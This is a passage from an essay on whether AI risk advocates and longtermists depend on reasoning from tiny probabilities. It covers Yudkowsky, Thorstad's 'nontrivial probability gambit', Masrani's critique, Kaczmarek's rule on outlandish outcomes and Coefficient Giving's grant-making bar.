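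A fanatic can accept, as a point about human psychology, that people who use Pascalian reasoning achieve less. If that is true, the fanatic has a reason to discourage the habit. The fanatic and the AI risk advocate disagree only if the advocate adds that a life spent on long shots is worse for the world no matter how large the payoff.

That would be a probability threshold, the last of the four reasons and the only one that contradicts fanaticism. If she ignores every outcome less likely than 1 in 100,000, no payoff with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance can outweigh even a slight sure good. She then has to accept the problems with thresholds, such as rankings that the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Wilkinson describes as "absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability".

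It is hard to find an advocate who clearly holds this view. Yudkowsky came closest when he wrote that he was usually fine with dropping a one-time probability of 0.1 percent from his calculations, but he gave a different reason for ignoring small probabilities. He expected to encounter dozens of important possibilities, each with a probability of 0.01 percent, and thought that panicking over each of them would make it impossible to wait for a likelier one. This is a version of the claim that better options exist.

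In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky defended cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, against people who compared it to Pascal's wager because of its large payoff. He argued that the flaw in the wager is its "exponentially tiny" probability. He meant probabilities much smaller than one in a million, so any threshold this implies would be very low. On his account of Occam's razor, a hypothesis with 332 bits of complexity starts with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

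A strict threshold would also fail his own test for rules of reasoning, because it could leave the planet undefended against a real danger, as in Kosonen's asteroid example.

### "Cannot justifiably trade off"

Yudkowsky limited his disavowal in a sentence that is difficult to reconcile with the rest of it. He ruled out trade-offs between tiny improvements in existential risk and work that does not lead to an intergalactic civilisation, then added that there is "nonetheless no need to go on tracking tiny probabilities" when one expects to find medium-sized ones.

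The sentence may mean that nobody should give up even a tiny reduction in existential risk for the sake of ordinary good. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky used 10⁸⁰ centuries of life as a very rough figure for what the galaxies within reach could support. Saving a million people who each live another century adds 10⁶ centuries. By expected value, any chance above 1 in 10⁷⁴ of securing the whole future is better than saving them. On this interpretation, he put chances far smaller than any he had disclaimed ahead of ordinary good, only because the payoff was so large.

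Yudkowsky's claim comes close to fanaticism but is weaker. Fanaticism covers every probability above zero, including 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and allows payoffs larger than the universe could hold. In his sentence, Yudkowsky considers a single payoff and doesn't claim that the ranking would hold however small the chance became.

The other interpretation is that people should not make the comparison at all. A donor who argues that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the galaxies outweighs a hospital would then be making the trade Yudkowsky forbids. This interpretation fits the start of his paragraph, where he disclaims "all forms of Pascalian reasoning".

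The wording fits the first interpretation better. "Nonetheless" suggests that he had just conceded that tiny probabilities carry some weight. If he had already told readers to leave them out of the comparison, he would have had nothing to qualify. The clarification he added to the post also compares only projects that reduce existential risk, and does not mention hospitals.

His choice of measure, the probability of a good long-term outcome, helps explain how he could hold both views. Someone who counts only that probability never has to multiply it by a payoff. But a hospital adds almost nothing to that probability, and the reason for using the measure is that the long-term future is so much larger than anything else.

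If the first interpretation is right, Yudkowsky's rejection of Pascalian reasoning depends on the factual claim that larger chances are available. If they weren't, his ranking would imply that people should pursue the tiny ones.

### A world with only one-in-a-million chances

If the best available project against existential risk had a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the same $1 billion would otherwise buy bednets, the four reasons for refusing would support different choices.

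| Reason for refusing | Closest statement by an advocate | Contradicts fanaticism? | Advice in this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better options exist | Yudkowsky and Bensinger on choosing projects | No | The reason no longer applies |
| Nobody can estimate such odds | Brennan on odds of 1 in a billion | No | Accept if there is good evidence for the estimate |
| It is a bad way to run a life | Yudkowsky on odds of 1 in 10,000 | No | Don't build a career on it, though a foundation could still pay for it |
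| Outcomes below a threshold don't count | Yudkowsky on dropping 0.1 percent, taken literally | Yes | Refuse, whatever the payoff, if the threshold is above one in a million |

Fanaticism alone does not determine whether to favour the project either, because 10¹⁴ lives may not be a large enough payoff. Expected value theory does favour it.

Yudkowsky would probably question whether anyone could be in this world, since he suspected people of making their estimates too low. His suspicion is a good reason for a real person to check her numbers, but it does not settle what she should do if they are right.

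In an April Fool's Day post in 2022, whose seriousness he left open, Eliezer Yudkowsky declared survival unattainable and proposed that people work for "dignity", measured by humanity's log odds of survival. On this scale, doubling the chance of survival from 1 in a million to 2 in a million counts for about as much as doubling it from 1 to 2 percent, although the second improvement is worth 10,000 times more in expected value. The proposal gives people a reason to keep working even when survival is very unlikely, but it does so by changing how they measure success.

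The advocates' own community has noticed the problem. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the non-religious winter celebration Secular Solstice, calls the claim that AI safety relies on Pascalian reasoning a strawman, and denies that any major advocate has argued that way. It then considers the possibility that the odds of success have become very low. It points out that someone who ignores a beggar's promise to prevent a catastrophe has the same reason to ignore his promise of a utopia.

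At least some advocates accept a limit on how small a probability is worth acting on. In 2022, Bensinger gave an example of pointless work in which humanity's odds of survival start at 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, to show that the basic logic of anti-Pascalian reasoning still applies when humanity's prospects are poor.

The example is weaker evidence of a threshold than it seems. Even 10⁸⁰ centuries of life multiplied by such a probability is practically zero, so someone who strictly maximised expected value would stop working too. Bensinger would contradict fanaticism only if he would also stop working for payoffs larger than 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which he did not discuss.

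People who reject fanaticism may also have to accept the one-in-a-million project, for the reason Wilkinson's ancient Egypt example illustrates. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) suggests that longtermists can rely on this argument if they can raise the probability of an astronomical payoff by more than about one in a billion, but not if they can raise it by only, say, 1 in 10³⁰.

Suppose uncertainty about the total value in the universe follows the Cauchy distribution from the Egyptian example. The one-in-a-million project then stochastically dominates the bednets if there is at most a 50 percent chance that the true total lies within about 200 billion lives of the middle estimate. Two hundred billion is roughly twice the number of humans who have ever lived, so anyone unsure whether other planets are inhabited could easily be that uncertain. The paper warns that a full answer would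 need a realistic model of this uncertainty, which it calls a large project in itself.

### Whether fanaticism is sufficient or necessary for longtermism

People in the movement sometimes say that fanaticism is sufficient but not necessary for longtermism. One version of the argument assumes more than 10³⁶ future lives, so lowering existential risk by even 10⁻³⁰ percent would save at least 10,000 lives in expectation. Its proponents then claim that a career in the field should achieve far more than this.

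The argument above needs expected value theory, the estimate of 10³⁶ lives and the assumption that the work does more good than harm. Fanaticism alone is not sufficient. It implies that a large enough payoff would justify any odds, but it does not establish how many people will live in the future or whether anyone can help them.

The claim that fanaticism is not necessary is easier to defend. A project costing $1 billion has to save 250,000 lives in expectation to match spending the same amount on bednets, so the lower its chance of success, the more future lives must be at stake.

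| Chance that $1 billion prevents the catastrophe | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 250 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10³⁵ |

If a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the case for it requires a future population only about three times as large as today's. At 1 in a billion, the required population exceeds Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, and at 1 in 10³⁰ it exceeds their main estimate of 10²⁴. The case then depends on figures such as Bostrom's 10⁵² digital lives. The less likely a project is to succeed, the more its supporters need both an enormous estimate of the future population and a willingness to act on tiny probabilities.

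An advocate who thinks the odds are good can therefore be a longtermist without accepting fanaticism. A philosopher can also accept fanaticism and reject longtermism, for instance because she thinks nobody can predict how present actions will affect the far future.

### Refusing the mugger without refusing fanaticism

An advocate who would not pay Pascal's mugger does not necessarily reject fanaticism. Kaczmarek's unpublished paper *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for someone's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for the same pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now.

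The two offers have the same expected value by stipulation. Kaczmarek would refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's. Someone who maximizes expected value would accept both, while someone who ignores small enough probabilities would refuse both. Kaczmarek argues that the decision should depend on how outlandish the outcome is. Snow in Los Angeles would be a surprise, but a working spell would force people to abandon their best understanding of the world.

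His first attempt at a rule let people ignore outcomes that are too far from their model of the world. This is a problem when they are unsure which model is right. Someone might think two theories of gravity are equally likely and own a device that would destroy the world if one were true and do nothing if the other were. If she averages how far-fetched the disaster is across the two theories, it may seem remote enough to ignore, even though she thinks it has a 50 percent chance of happening.

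Kaczmarek proposed that an outcome is outlandish only if it occurs solely in models that a person barely believes, and her combined confidence in those models is tiny. He held that people may ignore such outcomes, but he was inclined to let them pay Pascal's mugger too.

For people who use his permission, Kaczmarek saves only a restricted version of fanaticism, because the full thesis covers every probability above zero, including the chance that the spell works. He also brings back a threshold, since someone has to decide how small a share of confidence counts as tiny. But the threshold applies to theories about the world, so people can still take long shots that depend on ordinary events.

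Applied to AI, the rule would count a project's one-in-a-million chance of success, as it counts the chance of snow in Los Angeles, if success depended on ordinary events such as a grant, a discovery and a change in the law. Someone who scarcely believes any theory on which AI could take over the world could still ignore the project. She and the advocates would then disagree about AI, not about how to treat small probabilities.

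Yudkowsky's solution is also compatible with fanaticism. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he considered a "leverage penalty" that makes doubt grow in proportion to the number of people affected. Applied too rigidly, the penalty has absurd results. The "muggle" of the title still refuses to believe that the mugger can save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), even after he opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers.

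Yudkowsky checked whether the penalty would also rule out the idea that people alive now could determine the fate of the galaxies. He estimated an initial probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ that the 100 billion humans who have ever lived would be responsible for 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. The evidence that someone is a human on Earth before the galaxies have been settled can therefore easily outweigh the penalty.

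The leverage penalty is a claim about how much probability to assign to a payoff, whereas fanaticism is a claim about how to rank options once the probabilities are assigned. Someone can therefore accept both and still refuse Pascal's mugger.

### When a disagreement makes a movement inconsistent

Monton and Wilkinson contradict each other, since Monton ignores small enough probabilities and Wilkinson denies that anyone should. Their disagreement doesn't make either of them inconsistent. But a person would be inconsistent if she used a probability threshold to dismiss Pascal's mugger and then appealed to fanaticism to defend her favourite charity.

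Critics of a movement often treat its best-known member's opinions as everyone's. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to an article that claimed to be about the LessWrong community but mostly criticised Yudkowsky's beliefs. He accepted that this was partly fair, because Yudkowsky founded the community and his writings are very influential there. But he pointed out that Isaac Newton's belief that the dimensions of Solomon's Temple were the key to understanding the universe is a poor argument against gravity.

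Members of this movement also disagree openly. Brennan, for example, is scornful of some longtermists in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. The EA Forum's collectively written entry *Pascal's Mugging* comes closest to a shared statement. It argues that the case for working on these causes is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Advocates and fanatics could both accept this comparison, so it does not commit the movement to either side.

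A group can still hold inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three people run a fund and vote on whether to support an AI safety project.

| Member | Are the project's odds tiny? | Should people act on tiny odds? | Fund the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
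| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Ana reasons like Yudkowsky, and Ben reasons like a philosopher who accepts fanaticism. Each of the fund's three members has a coherent view. But majorities of them hold that the odds are tiny, that people should not act on tiny odds, and that the fund should still pay for the project.

This need not be a problem if the members only want to agree on a grant, because Ana and Ben can support the same project for different reasons, as people in a political coalition often do. It becomes a problem when the fund has to explain itself as a single body. If it raises money with Ben's argument and answers critics with Ana's, it will give donors and critics incompatible explanations for the grant.

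## Whether advocates return to tiny probabilities when their estimates are challenged

Some critics think AI risk advocates change their argument when someone challenges it. An advocate starts with an ordinary probability, such as a 10 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe. When a critic disputes the figure, the advocate replies that so much is at stake that even a small chance would justify action. Someone who argues like this has not really rejected Pascalian reasoning, because she returns to it when her estimate is challenged.

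### The argument people heard in 2015

In an early version of the complaint, the argument from tiny probabilities came first. Wiblin (2015) wrote in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* that most people who work on AI think their chances of affecting the outcome are "entirely macroscopic", like a voter's. A commenter answered that "Pascal's mugging" was still the right reply to arguments in Bostrom's style, which multiply a tiny reduction in risk by a vast number of future lives. The commenter said that most of the arguments they heard for work on existential risk were of this kind, and that many AI risk advocates had made them in person.

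A defender of the field had asked Bostrom, who denied putting the argument that way to a journalist. Another reader thought the journalist had taken it from one of Bostrom's papers. The defender then accepted that people had made the argument, but said it was neither the main nor the best reason for the work, and that critics should answer the strongest case before dismissing the field. The commenter understood why the criticism might frustrate people who relied on those other reasons, but did not find such exchanges interesting, because any group can respond to a rebuttal of one argument by saying that its others still stand.

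One person's recollection can't show how common the argument was. It is also unclear whether the same advocates used both arguments.

### Thorstad's "nontrivial probability gambit"

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes the charge in its usual form in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He argues that longtermism depends on claims that are initially implausible and have too little evidence behind them. One is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which in its strong versions holds that existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, but will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stay low for at least a million years.

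Longtermists need the risk to fall eventually, because a species that faces a high risk in every century does not last long. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for ever, and 10 billion people live in each century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect about five centuries of life including this one, or 50 billion lives. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Under these assumptions, spending it would save 500,000 lives in expectation, twice as many as spending it on bednets. With their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, it would save 4,000 times as many as bednets.

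Suppose a longtermist concedes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but gives it a 1 percent chance. One percent of 10¹⁴ lives is a trillion lives, so the $1 billion saves at least 10 million lives in expectation, 40 times as many as bednets would. Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. The longtermist gives no new evidence for the disputed claim, and says only that it deserves some nontrivial probability and that this is enough.

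Thorstad's clearest example comes from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gives Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people a 0.01 percent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people. Lowering existential risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives in expectation. The blogger argues that even if Thorstad's objections made the reduction a hundred times less valuable, it would easily beat anything that helps people now.

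The chance that Bostrom's figure is right and that the action makes the difference is 0.01 percent of 1 in 10²⁰, or 1 in 10²⁴. Even Monton, who ignores only probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion, would ignore it. The argument depends entirely on the size of the payoff, so it is Pascalian reasoning. The 1 percent concession is much less extreme, because the $1 billion would still have a 1-in-10-million chance of securing the long future.

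Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. In his "time of carols" hypothesis, all future people are tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks we should respond by arguing that the scenario is implausible, rather than by inventing a cheerful one to cancel it out. Most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, he argues, because there are countless alternatives and only one can be true. He would readily put the time of carols below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and he thinks it far from obvious that the combined claims in the time of perils hypothesis deserve a probability of 1 percent, or even 1 in 10¹⁵.

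He adds that nobody can use the gambit repeatedly without undermining their case, because each use lowers the expected value of their project. Longtermists also use it to answer doubts about how to act under uncertainty and about competing moral duties. The table below assumes that each concession gives an independent claim a 1 percent chance of being true, and that the $1 billion achieves nothing if any claim is false.

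| Future lives if every claim is true | Value of the $1 billion compared with bednets | After one concession | Concessions before bednets win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 4,000 times | 40 times | 2 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 trillion times | 400 billion times | 7 |
| 10⁵² | 4 × 10⁴¹ times | 4 × 10³⁹ times | 21 |

Thorstad doubts that longtermists could use the gambit a dozen times. He is right on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, but on Bostrom's estimate longtermists could use it 20 times. A longtermist who keeps making concessions therefore has a reason to adopt the largest population estimates, which are also in dispute. Larger estimates don't help people who ignore tiny probabilities, though. After six concessions the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁷, which is small enough that even Monton would ignore it.

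### What counts as negligible

Thorstad's other example was Chappell, who had written that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. In the discussion of the post, Chappell replied that the number was only an illustration. He had been criticising an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that this might count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. That conclusion doesn't follow, since a hypothesis that is probably false can still matter, just as an unlikely house fire is worth insuring against.

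Chappell also accused Thorstad of unfairly requiring longtermists to argue at length for a 1 percent probability while treating a negligible one as the default. People start with different views about what is implausible, and Chappell found some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, such as his apparent confidence that humans could not settle other star systems within 2,000 years. Another commenter pointed out that nobody is trying to bring about endless carols, whereas most people want humanity to survive and will work towards it.

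Thorstad answered that academic readers already know that unlikely outcomes matter. He had not given a probability in his papers because his arguments could not support one. But if his arguments can't support a particular figure, they also can't show that the right figure is negligible, which the case against longtermism requires.

Choosing 1 percent by default is no safer. A critic of Chappell in the same discussion imagined asking seven-year-olds whether the force of gravity varies with distance to the power of −2 (the correct answer), −20 or −200. If 60 percent chose correctly and the rest split evenly, the average would be −45.2. Cutting each wrong answer's weight to 3.3 percent would still give about −9.2, because even small weights can badly distort an average when the wrong answers are extreme. A commenter on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* similarly suspected, without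 offering data, that percentages people choose because they look conservative are often not conservative enough.

Chappell said that he tends to answer Pascal's mugger by lowering the probability in proportion to the payoff, and that he finds the stakes of existential risk much more credible. Neither he nor Bentham's Bulldog is among the advocates who disavowed Pascalian reasoning, so Thorstad's examples do not show that people such as Yudkowsky abandon their rule against it when challenged.

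The AI safety FAQ entry *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* answers that disaster is quite plausible and perhaps probable. A footnote adds, without endorsing a Pascalian argument, that such an argument might be the only way to justify caring if there were good reason to think catastrophe extremely improbable. The ordinary case for concern therefore depends on the estimate that catastrophe is not extremely improbable.

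Some defenders avoid tiny probabilities by arguing for higher estimates. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* answers a writer who supposed that nobody could tell a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance. It argues that people who are deeply uncertain should guess closer to 50 percent, because being uncertain about a claim is different from being sceptical of it. This works for a question with two possible answers and no other information, but not for a set of competing predictions, which can't all be close to 50 percent.

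### Masrani and the invented numbers

In a blog post, Vaden Masrani (2020) criticised a draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which a donor called Shivani considers where to give $10,000. A malaria charity would save about three lives. Work to prevent a repressive world government would save the equivalent of 100 lives in expectation, and AI safety work 100,000, if a quadrillion people are yet to live. Masrani objected that the malaria figure came from careful measurement, while the other two had no basis.

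He argued that because no data constrain the numbers, a longtermist can always adjust the payoff and the probability until the far future takes priority. Nothing could refute such an argument, and anyone could use it to argue for moving money away from any charity, or even from work on existential risk by inventing "super x-risks" with larger payoffs.

Masrani exaggerated how easily the conclusion changes. He remarked that Shivani could have kept her money in malaria if the draft had assumed only ten trillion future people. This is true of the world government, which would save one life instead of 100, but AI safety would still save 1,000. The malaria charity does better than AI safety only if there will be fewer than about 30 billion future people, or if money spent on AI safety is much less effective than the draft assumed. A critic can argue for either. But Masrani was right that the numbers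 are imprecise. The draft assumed at least a quadrillion future people, and Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is now a billion times larger.

Masrani also argued that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. In an endless row of alternating black and white balls, half seem to be black, but if the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. If the black balls stand for futures that end in catastrophe, he thought, it makes no sense to ask how likely a catastrophe is.

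The best answer to Masrani came from a commenter in *A case against strong longtermism*, the forum discussion of his post. The commenter argued that if infinitely many possible futures made estimates impossible, nobody could estimate how many guests will come to a party tomorrow, because a housemate might walk in and shout any whole number. People ignore such differences and estimate only the number of guests. The population in a trillion years is also one number, and it is far harder to estimate because we lack evidence, not because there are infinitely many possibilities. MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, added that Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not rely on infinities. Masrani still maintained in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that the undefined future undermines longtermism.

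Masrani's complaint about invented numbers is harder to answer. He suggested comparing subjective probabilities only with other subjective probabilities, never with measured ones. But a donor choosing between bednets and AI safety can't follow this rule and would need another way to decide. Zach Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, shared Masrani's worry about utopian movements but thought his attack on expected utility was misplaced. In a forum comment, a writer who appears to be Freitas-Groff discussed a rule from economics for people who distrust their probabilities, which judges each option by the most pessimistic probabilities they consider. The writer concluded that this rule would more likely lead them to try to prevent long-term suffering than to reject longtermism.

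Another participant, Owen, thought nobody should make decisions by literally calculating expected future lives. He still believed that the long-term effects of people's actions predictably matter more than the short-term ones, even if one capped the size of the future. A cap would stop someone from rescuing an argument by raising the payoff, but it would not provide evidence that a particular project works.

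A later critique from inside the movement, also called *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, calculated how small a reduction in existential risk could justify a project if the future is large. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, a project matches GiveWell's top charities if each $100 lowers existential risk by 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. At that rate, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower the risk by about 5 in a quadrillion. The critique accepts that existential risk is important and recommends well-supported ways of reducing it over highly speculative ones.

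### Members who accept fanaticism

Some advocates openly accept reasoning from tiny probabilities from the start, so they don't need to return to it. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a "card-carrying fanatic" and refers readers to another of his posts. Much of that post presents the arguments of Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson, but he also imagines many copies of a person across the universe, each offered the same gamble. If there are enough copies, the world will almost certainly go better if they all choose the option with the higher expected value. He argues that the existence of copies can't change what anyone should do, so a person with no copies should choose that option too. Someone who rejects fanaticism can reply that the copies do matter, because with enough of them someone will almost certainly win, while a person gambling alone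 will almost certainly lose.

He concludes that people who accept fanaticism should seriously consider working on AI safety, and should care less about whether they are likely to make a difference. In 2013, Yudkowsky defended the same kind of work by arguing that the project as a whole had a reasonable chance of success.

The blogger also thinks that even people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly behave like fanatics. If they give it a 1 percent chance, a long shot worth 10²⁸ lives to a fanatic is still worth 10²⁶ lives to them. Thorstad cites this as another use of the gambit. The argument works only if people should average moral theories by expected value, and someone who rejects fanaticism about outcomes has no obvious reason to use expected value for theories.

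Others in the movement reject fanaticism. Shiller (2022), in *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*, argued that consistent fanatics would have to support bizarre causes, such as converting people to a particular religion, and concluded that people should disregard at least some low probabilities. *Against being fanatical* also opposes the view, but concedes that rejecting it means giving up attractive principles of rational choice. According to *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology*, members treat a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical as a sign that something has gone wrong. A commenter agreed that this might be a norm, but suspected that ordinary expected value calculations would explain much of the behaviour.

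In a later forum dispute, one member wrote that trying to stop everyone dying isn't fanatical when there is a specific and fairly likely way it could happen. Another called this "fairly fanatical", citing the Global Priorities Institute summary's example of spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance. The first member replied that they knew of nobody working on the problem who thought $1 billion would achieve so little, except possibly Yudkowsky and Soares. People who are nearly certain of disaster may have the lowest estimates of what money can do.

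The second member also compared whole lifetimes. Someone who gives regularly to GiveWell's charities or stays vegan for life probably has a better than even chance of helping, whereas one person's career in existential risk will almost certainly not be what prevents a catastrophe. The comparison is fair and shows that such a career is much less likely to succeed than ordinary charity, although its odds may still be far higher than those in Pascal's mugging.

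The two members meant different things by "fanatic." The second did not object to acting fanatically and was open to paying Pascal's mugger. The first used the word for someone who spends a career looking for ways to create infinitely large baby universes. Both found that idea strange, and the second decided that they had not disagreed much.

### What people do when their estimates fall

Arguments on a forum are weak evidence of what motivates people. A better test is whether they leave the cause when their own estimate of the risk falls. People in the movement disagree about how much the case for their work depends on future generations. The internal critique discusses arguments from around 2022, including those of Scott Alexander and the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who think existential risk is high enough to matter even without counting future generations. Eli Lifland thinks that, without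 counting them, reducing the risk isn't much more effective than the best ways of helping people now.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill the eight billion people alive today, and a donor ignores everyone who might live later. To save as many lives in expectation as bednets would, $1 billion would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 32,000.

| Estimated risk from AI | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
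|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 31% |
| 0.001% | More than all of it |

An advocate whose estimate of AI risk falls from 10 to 1 percent can keep working on it without changing her argument. If her estimate falls to 0.001 percent and she justifies the same work by citing 10²⁴ future lives, she is relying on Pascalian reasoning, as critics charge. The charge doesn't apply if she moves to another cause instead.

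In the best-documented case, the lowered estimate was still far from a tiny probability. Around 2020, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 percent, after his estimate had reportedly fallen by a factor of ten. He still thought it "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern", and he did not appeal to the number of future people in that answer. At 0.1 percent, $1 billion would have to remove 3 percent of the risk to be cost-effective, which is demanding but not Pascalian. His estimate predates today's AI systems, so it is evidence of how he reasoned then, not of the present risk.

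More recent examples come from the discussion of Thorstad's 2025 post. One participant guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years was about 1 in 10 million. They did not appeal to the size of the future, arguing that the chance of bringing about an enormously valuable future shrinks faster than its value grows. Another said that, partly because of similar doubts, they applied a very high discount rate to the far future and were not writing papers on longtermism. Neither response is what one would expect if the charge were true, but neither participant described leaving the cause after a change of mind.

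Yudkowsky's case is different because he came to think disaster was almost unavoidable. In 2022 he proposed working for "dignity". He neither gave up the work nor appealed to the size of the stakes, so his position matches neither response the test distinguishes.

People who stay in the field are also easier to observe than people who leave, and anyone who decides that the risk is one in a million has little reason to stay. A forum member who had collected published estimates told Garfinkel that his was the second lowest they had seen, and that the lowest came from someone they did not count as part of the AI safety community.

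The chance of influencing the outcome may be a better estimate to follow than the probability of catastrophe. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a commenter said that everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety thought this chance was too low. Another asked how large it must be to justify a career, as opposed to easy precautions like wearing a seatbelt. If advocates named a minimum chance in advance, it would be much easier to test whether they return to tiny probabilities when challenged.

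## What the funders' rules and grants show

Few advocates name the smallest chance they would act on, but funders have to decide which odds are worth paying for. Their published rules and grants are better evidence of what they believe than forum comments. Coefficient Giving is the most informative case because it gives on a large scale to both AI safety and global health, and it explains its choices at length.

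### Four worldviews instead of one ranking

A large donor faces moral questions that more evidence would not settle, such as how to compare saving lives now with saving lives in the future, or how much the suffering of chickens matters. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why the organisation divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. These worldviews favour global health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and animal welfare.

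Coefficient Giving could instead give everything to the worldview with the highest expected value. It agrees that this would be right if it knew which worldview was best, and it thinks philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt. It decides against backing a single worldview because the ranking depends on values. Campaigns against factory farming may do far more good per dollar than health programmes if one gives a chicken's suffering even a little weight, but they are worthless if one gives it none. The organisation doubts that any single scale could measure both kinds of good, and it accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

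This is not the same as rejecting fanaticism, because fanaticism ranks gambles whose payoffs lie on one scale of value, and Coefficient Giving denies that it has such a scale. In practice, though, dividing the money protects the health budget from arguments about the size of the future. If a researcher raised the estimate of expected future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴, preventing extinction would become ten billion times more valuable under the catastrophe worldview, but that alone would not move any money away from malaria.

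Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) set out the original version of the policy for what was then the Open Philanthropy Project. In the EA Forum copy, he states that the organisation aimed to be "risk neutral", and the policy has never rested on a dislike of long odds. He saw other problems with relying on a single worldview, including diminishing returns, since the best opportunities in any area run out. Coefficient Giving admits that this reason weakens when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the rest, and that it might choose differently if it came to believe this.

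### Hits-based giving and the minimum return

Coefficient Giving says it aims for the highest expected value when choosing individual grants. According to its *Hits-Based Giving*, it would consider two $1 million grants equally promising if one were certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. The term "hits-based" comes from businesses such as venture capital, where a few big successes pay for many failures. When Karnofsky introduced the policy in *Hits-based giving* (2016), he was open to funding work with a more than 90 percent chance of failing.

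The organisation turns this into a minimum return, which it calls its bar. One unit of value is the benefit of giving $1 to someone earning $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life is worth about 100,000 units. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets the bar at about 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A grant with a near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar would pass, and so would one with a 10 percent chance of 30,000. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the organisation halved the bar for global health and wellbeing to about 1,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $100.

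A 10 percent chance is nothing like Pascal's mugging, but the bar sets no minimum probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of 30 trillion units per dollar would pass too. If only people now alive count, such grants can't pass, because the payoff has an upper limit. At the new bar, a $1 million grant has to produce 10,000 years of healthy life in expectation. If the eight billion people alive have an average of 40 healthy years left, they have 320 billion between them. Even a grant that might save all of them would need at least a 1-in-32-million chance of doing so. If future people count without limit, there is no such minimum.

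Coefficient Giving discourages long shots in other ways too. It suspects that its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants when a risky one looks better on paper. This reasoning is similar to Karnofsky's objection to trusting estimates that rest on tiny probabilities. Coefficient Giving also won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like, and it considers how much damage a misguided grant might do. Staff forecast their grants' odds of success and later check those forecasts, but they could hardly check a forecast of one in a billion.

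A small grant for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint illustrates the method. The scanner would have to pass regulators' accuracy checks, regulators in badly affected countries would have to use it, and their inspections would have to reduce the lead in paint. Staff estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the probabilities. They expected the $350,000 grant to reduce the global burden of lead by 0.16 percent, which is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or some 6,500 units per dollar. A critic can dispute any of these steps, whereas someone facing Pascal's mugger can examine only the mugger's word.

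In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, one of the organisation's leaders recalled expecting its most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very risky, but concluded that philanthropists can have a high impact anywhere between the two.

### Why it funds work on AI risk

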